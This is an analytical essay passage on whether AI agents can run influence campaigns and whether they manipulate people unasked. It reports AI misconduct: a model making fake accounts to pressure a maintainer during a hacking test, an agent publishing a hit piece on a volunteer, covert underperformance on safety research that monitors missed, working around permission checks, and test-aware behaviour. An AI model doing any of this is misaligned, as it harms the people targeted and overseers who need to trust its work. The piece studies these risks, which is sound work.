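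The experiments measure persuasion among people who have agreed to read. Most fake accounts post to people who scroll past, if anyone sees the posts at all, and the campaign against Takaichi shows how small that audience can be. A realistic estimate of such accounts' influence would multiply the effect of a single message by the small share of people who stop to read it. Using the results for conversations would greatly overstate that influence.

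These experiments carry over better to the agent that impersonated an Iranian activist and talked to the activist's contacts. The contacts were already paying attention and thought they knew who was writing. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only conversations between strangers, and note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. A stolen identity could therefore be more persuasive than anything in these experiments, but only to the few dozen people who trusted its owner.

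The staff of an influence operation are another attentive audience. They question the model all day, read its answers and often act on them, and they don't have to be recruited with advertisements or payment. The model also doesn't have to keep up a persona with them, so it doesn't need to limit how much or how fast it writes. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern about misaligned systems persuading the people who audit them. Nobody has shown that 14 minutes of argument could turn a contractor's employee against the client who pays their wages. But if a model did try to change what an agency publishes, arguing with the editor might work better than hiding 100 posts a day from them.

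## Whether AI agents can run campaigns themselves, and whether they manipulate people unasked

In a persuasion experiment, researchers supply the listener and the topic. Someone running an influence operation also has to open accounts, give them believable identities, replace the ones that platforms ban and plan future posts. AI developers have begun testing whether a model can do all of this by itself. Whether a model would deceive people unasked is a separate question, and much of the evidence on it comes from two unplanned incidents in 2026.

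### Two campaigns on a simulated network

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes one such test. The model gets several simulated social media platforms and tools for creating or acquiring accounts, posting, and tracking how the posts perform. It must run a campaign lasting several weeks while the simulation bans some of its accounts and limits how often they can post.

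In one scenario, the model has to depress turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate by faking a grassroots movement. In the other, it has to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages suited to each group's culture.

To measure raw ability, Anthropic uses a helpful-only version of the model, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests. The harder levels of the test involve more personas, different platforms and a longer campaign. The model attempts each level eight times, and Anthropic reports the median score at the hardest level.

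| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 earned about 92% of the available points in the first scenario and 89% in the second.

An earlier version of the test, from April 2026, had 70 success criteria. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, the helpful-only model met an average of 59.5% of the criteria for voter suppression and 42.1% for polarisation. The older Claude Opus 4.6 met 54.4% and 33.7%. Anthropic later changed the method, so these percentages can't be compared with the scores out of 32. In the new version, Mythos 5.1 scored at least five points higher than Mythos 5 in both scenarios.

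Anthropic's compliance framework sets two thresholds for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally require several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run a deceptive operation from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships by itself, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

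Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive for two reasons. The model scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish between models near the threshold. The targets were also simulated users played by Claude, so nobody can check whether they would still hold a new belief a month later, and a Claude model may be unusually good at guessing what another Claude model will find convincing.

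These are good reasons, though a company also has an incentive not to announce that its product has crossed a danger threshold. An experiment on real people would be more informative, but testing manipulation on them without their knowledge would raise the same ethical problem as the secret experiment on Reddit.

The verdicts may also make the models look further apart than the scores do. Anthropic had judged the helpful-only Opus 5 to be "well below" the capability needed to run an autonomous operation. Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 by six points on voter suppression but by only 2.5 on polarisation, and with eight attempts per model, the smaller gap could be partly luck.

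### What the trained models refuse

The fully trained versions of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1, which have the usual training to refuse harmful requests, would not take part in either scenario. This is only partly reassuring because the test's purpose is explicit, whereas the operators Anthropic caught using Claude often asked for one piece of work at a time, such as 50 posts or a dashboard.

Other results in Anthropic's system card suggest that refusals become less reliable when a request is less direct. Mythos 5.1 declined nearly all of 300 single requests that broke the rules on elections. In longer conversations designed to weaken its refusals, it responded appropriately about 90% of the time. In one case, a user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. Mythos 5.1 never wrote the list, but while refusing, it described how to make one.

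The model also refused about 86% of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, covering surveillance, distributing harmful content and abuse at scale. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so the model is probably somewhat stricter for ordinary users.

### What a state's apparatus would add to a model's skills

In April, the helpful-only Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction for most steps of a campaign. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, it could not effectively manage personas and networks, coordinate content delivery, or trick many people into giving up information or access (social engineering). External evaluators reached the same conclusion.

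States and their contractors already had software for the first two of these jobs, such as Russia's Meliorator and the Istanbul firm's dashboards. So a fairly simple program could have made up for much of what Mythos Preview lacked, leaving the model to write the posts and decide when to use them.

The people running the influence operation could also have directed the model, but then they might have noticed if it was pursuing an aim of its own.

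By September this advantage had shrunk. Meliorator would add little to a model that scores 29.5 out of 32 with basic tools for opening accounts and posting. The scores are totals, so they don't show whether Mythos 5.1 has overcome each of the earlier weaknesses or gained its points elsewhere. The simulated network may also be easier to deceive than X. But the results are consistent with the suspicion that the apparatus would help a fairly weak AI most, and that models may not stay that weak for long.

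The test leaves out the parts of a state's operation that are hardest to copy, such as a Telegram channel with 1.4 million real subscribers, a retired general who will give interviews, or a ministry to take the blame. If newer models can run the accounts themselves, these are the main reasons left for a misaligned AI to want a state's operation instead of its own.

### Agents that know who is on their side

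AI agents might not need a human manager, or even a written plan, to act together. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025), at the University of Southern California and elsewhere, tested this on a simulated social network in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. They assigned 10 agents to run an influence campaign and had 40 others play ordinary users.

The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the campaign agents shared a goal but didn't know which other accounts were working towards it. In the second, they knew who their teammates were. In the third, they could also discuss strategy and vote on it. The researchers measured how closely the campaign agents connected with one another, how similar their posts were, how much they amplified the same content at the same time, and how quickly other accounts adopted their hashtags.

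Coordination increased from the first condition to the third, but most of the increase came from telling the agents who their teammates were. Those agents coordinated nearly as well as the ones that held discussions and votes.

This matters for the invented agency, where a model's planning notes would have been evidence against it. If agents can coordinate just by recognising one another, the agency may have much less to find. Copies of one model running a thousand fake accounts might well detect that they belong to the same network.

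The researchers gave the agents in the simulation their goal and a list of teammates. The experiment therefore supports the claim that agents can organise a campaign without further human direction, but it didn't test whether they would start one. It also can't establish that the campaign would have worked on people. The ordinary users were language models, which don't have work to distract them or friends who might find a hashtag embarrassing. A real audience might have ignored all ten accounts, as people mostly ignored the posts against Sanae Takaichi.

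The agents' coordination also has a cost, because platforms may catch a well-coordinated network more easily than accounts that act separately.

### Fake accounts in a hacking test

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 invented people to put pressure on someone, although its instructions did not ask it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the model on a hacking challenge that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time, and that the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

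AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into software that other people rely on, which is called a supply-chain attack. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

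AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives the results of the review that followed. In 10 of 122 runs of the challenge, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

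Mythos 5 took actions of this kind in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The worst of these actions was creating fake accounts to pressure somebody, so this is not the rate of manipulation. AISI also accepts that its test design helped enable the behaviour.

In October, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". By the start of September, it had raised its estimate of the risk of misaligned models causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

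Mythos 5 had no political cause and, as far as anyone knows, no lasting aim of its own. The testers had told it to get the protected data, and it manipulated a stranger as one step in a method nobody had assigned. The argument about a misaligned AI and the apparatus assumed a model that already had an unintended aim. The incident suggests that this assumption may be too strict, since an ordinary goal can be enough if a model doesn't respect the limits on how it may pursue it.

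In the example of the invented agency, the ministry might ask for more anger about food prices. If a journalist kept publishing accurate articles that explained the prices, the model might use 200 of the accounts to drive the journalist off social media. Nobody would have ordered this, but the agency might welcome it. A model could cause this kind of harm more easily than it could run the secret campaign against AI rules, because the staff would have less reason to stop it.

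The new accounts didn't persuade the maintainer. A persona with years of genuine software contributions might have done better, but the political accounts that states are known to run wouldn't have that history either.

### Replaying the incident

Mythos 5 may have thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the challenge in simulated copies of the original test and examined the model's reasoning (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

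The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

So the model's stated belief that nobody real was involved does not explain its behaviour very well. The belief may have been more like an excuse, though the researchers did not claim to have found such a motive. They saw similar but less prominent results in models from other developers, and recommended that evaluators count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when a model says it is in a simulation.

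A model in an influence operation might be even more likely to infer that no real people are involved, because it has no direct contact with its readers and many of the people in its instructions are invented. A request to run 1,000 fake citizens also closely resembles a scenario that a safety researcher would make up.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. If training explains it, the newer models should also behave better inside an influence operation, whereas better behavior that comes from awareness may last only until they are convinced that the work is real.

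### An attack on a volunteer

A few months earlier, in February 2026, an AI agent attacked the reputation of another software maintainer. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps run the popular charting program matplotlib, describes the attack in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Shambaugh had rejected a code change from the agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, because the project wanted a human to be responsible for such contributions. The agent then looked into Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post that accused the maintainer of prejudice and of guarding a position out of insecurity.

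The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and said they had not told the agent to attack anyone and had not read the post before it went up. But they had given the agent a written personality that encouraged strong opinions and included an instruction not to back down, and had mostly left it alone.

The owner has an obvious reason to blame the software, and outsiders can't check every instruction it received. If the owner's account is true, the owner made a fight more likely and the agent chose the target and the method, so the agent's failure and the owner's negligence were both partly to blame. If the owner did ask for the post, this was ordinary harassment carried out with an AI agent. Because of this uncertainty, the case is weaker evidence about what models do unasked than the AISI incident, where investigators had the transcripts.

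Each agent targeted one person who was preventing it from finishing a task. This fits the idea that manipulation can be useful to an AI without changing public opinion. The attack on Shambaugh did not get the code accepted, and it made the agent notorious. One blog post by a bot is easy to dismiss. If 50 accounts that seemed to belong to unconnected programmers had made the same complaint over several weeks, Shambaugh's colleagues might have wondered whether it had merit. An existing bot network could provide such accounts, although a capable agent could also buy them for a few dollars.

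### Departures that monitors miss

Neither of these agents was subtle. A model pursuing its own goals through an influence operation would have to do so without its users noticing, and there is now some evidence that models can do this.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research and didn't say so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To measure the effect, OpenAI tested Astra on matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was improving AI capabilities and about 10% when it was safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

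The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which sometimes involved tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. Its automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

If a model did the same thing in an influence operation, the result would probably be bad propaganda. A model with doubts about deceiving voters might write dull posts for a ministry and blame the platform, which would hurt the operator and give the model no power. But the finding weakens one assumption behind the case against the argument, because people who use a model every day may not notice that it is working against them, and a monitor may not detect it either.

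An agency could also use OpenAI's method for measuring the problem, which is to give a model pairs of tasks that differ only in subject and compare the results. But someone would first have to suspect which subjects the model treats differently.

Anthropic's evidence is mixed. When it monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety software or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few similar cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In these cases the model was pursuing the user's task, and Anthropic found no long-running deception or overtly malicious acts. The model in the invented agency slanted 2% of its posts, a rate at least 200 times higher.

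But Mythos 5.1 is also among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing a hidden side task without detection and at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. Adding a line about AI regulation to a post about bread is a fairly easy example of such a task. Anthropic treats these capabilities as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Anthropic also tests for political slant by giving the model 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, covering 150 topics, and checking whether both sides get answers of similar depth and quality. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without special instructions, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. This is good evidence against an obvious party-political bias that every copy of the model shares. The test could miss a bias about something else, such as how governments should treat AI. A Claude model also grades the answers,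 and it might share the tested model's bias.

Tests are harder to interpret when a model recognises them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined its models' internal states during behavioural tests for signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, released in November, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model could behave better because it knows someone is checking, or do something reckless because it thinks nothing is real, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

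### What training for influence does to a model

States might create part of the problem if they train a model to be more effective at propaganda. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences when selling products, campaigning in elections and posting on social media. The models learned from the messages that the audience preferred and were instructed to remain truthful.

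The models became more successful and less honest. In the election setting, a 4.9% increase in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. These are relative increases, so most messages may still have been honest even where the increase was large. The audiences were also language models, and people may respond differently.

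A contractor could train a model in the same way on the responses its fake accounts receive. The model would probably learn to lie more than its instructions require. Most propaganda agencies could tolerate that. It would be a loss of control only if the model also began deceiving its operators.

Work on emergent misalignment gives some reason to think bad habits can spread in that way. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the model did not mention to the user. The trained model gave malicious or anti-human answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the apparent intention behind it seems to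 have made the difference.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models, including very small ones, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also found it and largely reversed it by retraining the model on a few hundred good examples.

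Developers also see unwanted habits spread during training. Some of the exercises used to train Mythos 5.1 to operate a computer accidentally rewarded it for guessing passwords. Anthropic found that the model then cheated in related ways on exercises it had not trained on, and removed the faulty exercises from future training.

None of these experiments trained a model on a state's archive of propaganda. Such training might make a model more likely to deceive everyone, including its operators, or the model might learn to treat propaganda as a job, much as it treated insecure code written for a class. The experiment seems easy enough to run with an open-weight model, though the contractors are best placed to run it.

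Even if the training did make a model broadly malicious, the contractor might well notice, because a model that tells users AI should enslave them is easy to identify as faulty. The worrying case for the apparatus is a model that pursues a steady aim and is restrained enough to hide it, but emergent misalignment looks more like erratic hostility.

### Thresholds for manipulation

AI companies disagree about whether manipulation belongs among the most severe risks. OpenAI's original framework for dangerous capabilities, published in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the April 2025 version and said it would address the problem through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

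Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would be likely to result. The revision also addressed models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, change or shut them down.

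The experiments on persuasion give some support to both decisions. AI is very persuasive with people who agree to listen, which is a reason to keep measuring its persuasiveness. But most of the effect fades, and few strangers agree to listen, so AI persuasion looks less like a threat on the scale of a biological weapon.

Anthropic's thresholds are the closest match to an influence operation because they cover how much of a campaign a model can run and how little human oversight it needs, but they still measure only ability. A model can deceive one person without being able to run a national campaign. Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure one maintainer in July, when its helpful-only version was scoring about 24 out of 32 on the campaign test, well below the later model's result.

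Similarly, a developer could hold back a model that passed the Tier 2 threshold, or add safeguards to it, but the decision would apply only to its own models. The Chinese police unit that says it ran DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers would not need to have a more capable model tested before using it.
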